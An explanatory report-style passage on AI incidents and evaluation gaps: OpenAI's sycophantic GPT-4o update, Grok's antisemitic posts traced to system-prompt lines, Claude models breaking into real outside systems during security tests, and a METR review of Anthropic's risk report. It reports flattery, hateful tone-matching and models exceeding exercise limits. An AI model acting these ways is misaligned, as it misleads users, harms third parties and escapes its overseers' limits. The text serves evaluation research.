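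The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks:

- Automated tests of abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI ran its safety checks before trying a model on users.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some said that it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

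None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, so a poor result on them would not have stopped a launch. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

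OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem by weakening the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This fits the finding by Sharma and colleagues that people's preferences partly reward agreement. It also explains why the user trial didn't help. The trial relied on much the same kind of approval that had pushed the model towards flattery, and tests that both measure whether users are pleased have the same blind spot.

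After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. It also planned an early trial for users who chose to take part and give feedback. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over its behaviour during tasks, which is some evidence that the launch policy had an effect.

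The case shows that a model can pass a large company's safety tests and still have a fault that users notice within days. OpenAI published no toxicity or refusal scores for the withdrawn version, so readers can't tell whether the sycophantic model had a near-perfect score.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies, which is the kind of output that toxicity benchmarks test for. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported that xAI deleted posts and told users it had begun blocking hate speech before Grok posts it.

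Early press reports focused on a line that xAI had added to Grok's system prompt over the preceding holiday weekend. The line told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed it on the Tuesday of the posts, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Czopek (2025) also linked the posts to this line in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, but thought the material Grok draws on had probably played a part too.

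xAI's own explanation, published that weekend, was more specific. An update to the software that feeds Grok had brought back outdated code for 16 hours, and this made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the statement). To find the cause, xAI's engineers removed parts of the instructions and watched how the replies changed. They blamed three lines, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2025). One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. If a thread already contained hate speech, Grok followed its tone instead of declining.

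xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the language model behind Grok, in a passage that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) also quotes. Musk was less sure. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model, a remark found in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*.

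Both can be partly right. If removing a few lines stopped the posts, the lines were a cause, but another model might not have written such posts when given the same lines. In *DecodingTrust*, misleading instructions made GPT-4 write something toxic for every prompt, while Llama 2-Chat's toxicity hardly changed. Toxic output therefore depends on the model's training, its deployed instructions and the text it receives, and a toxicity score applies to the combination the evaluator tested.

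xAI could have caught this failure by running a benchmark on hostile threads each time it changed Grok's instructions, with the new instructions in place. Standard suites don't do this. A year later, *AIR-BENCH Live* gave a newer model, Grok 4.3, scores of 0.62 for hate speech and 0.25 for offensive language, where 1 means the model refused every request. Those scores suggest Grok still granted many requests for abusive text. But they come from individual requests, so they don't show how the account on X would answer someone else's hateful post.

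### Why incidents don't give failure rates

One incident is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. A well-documented incident can also reveal the cause and which check missed it, and developers can turn it into a new test, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update. But it can't show how often a model fails. If people use a model $N$ times, it fails with probability $p$, and somebody notices and reports a share $d$ of the failures, the expected number of reports is

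$$I = N\,p\,d$$

Suppose people report ten failures in a million uses. If they report every failure, the failure rate is one in 100,000. If they report only one failure in 1,000, the rate is one in 100. For most incidents, outsiders know neither the number of uses nor the share of failures reported. That share also varies between kinds of harm. Thousands of people can see an antisemitic post on X within minutes, but a flattered user in a private chat may never realise anything went wrong. One fault may therefore be reported more often than another only because it is easier to see.

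Even a company with full records has trouble determining $N$. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three of the cases in about 141,000 test records. The fourth was in a set of records it had overlooked. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found no more cases of similar severity. Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Neither is the failure rate, because many of those runs gave the model no opportunity to break into anything.

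A failure rate requires a count of all comparable opportunities, including those in which nothing went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute had such a count when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%). This rate applies to that exercise, which ran with the safeguards of Anthropic's public models switched off, and not to use by ordinary customers.

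### Why METR thought the risk was low

A lack of catastrophic incidents is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely, based on several claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument in October.

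The reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the conclusions stayed the same.

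If METR is right, the absence of catastrophes so far is weak evidence that the models are well aligned, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one, however it was trained. A more capable model with the same refusal rate could therefore pose a much higher risk. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in the limitations of its report, where it notes that capabilities and behaviour can change suddenly as models grow.
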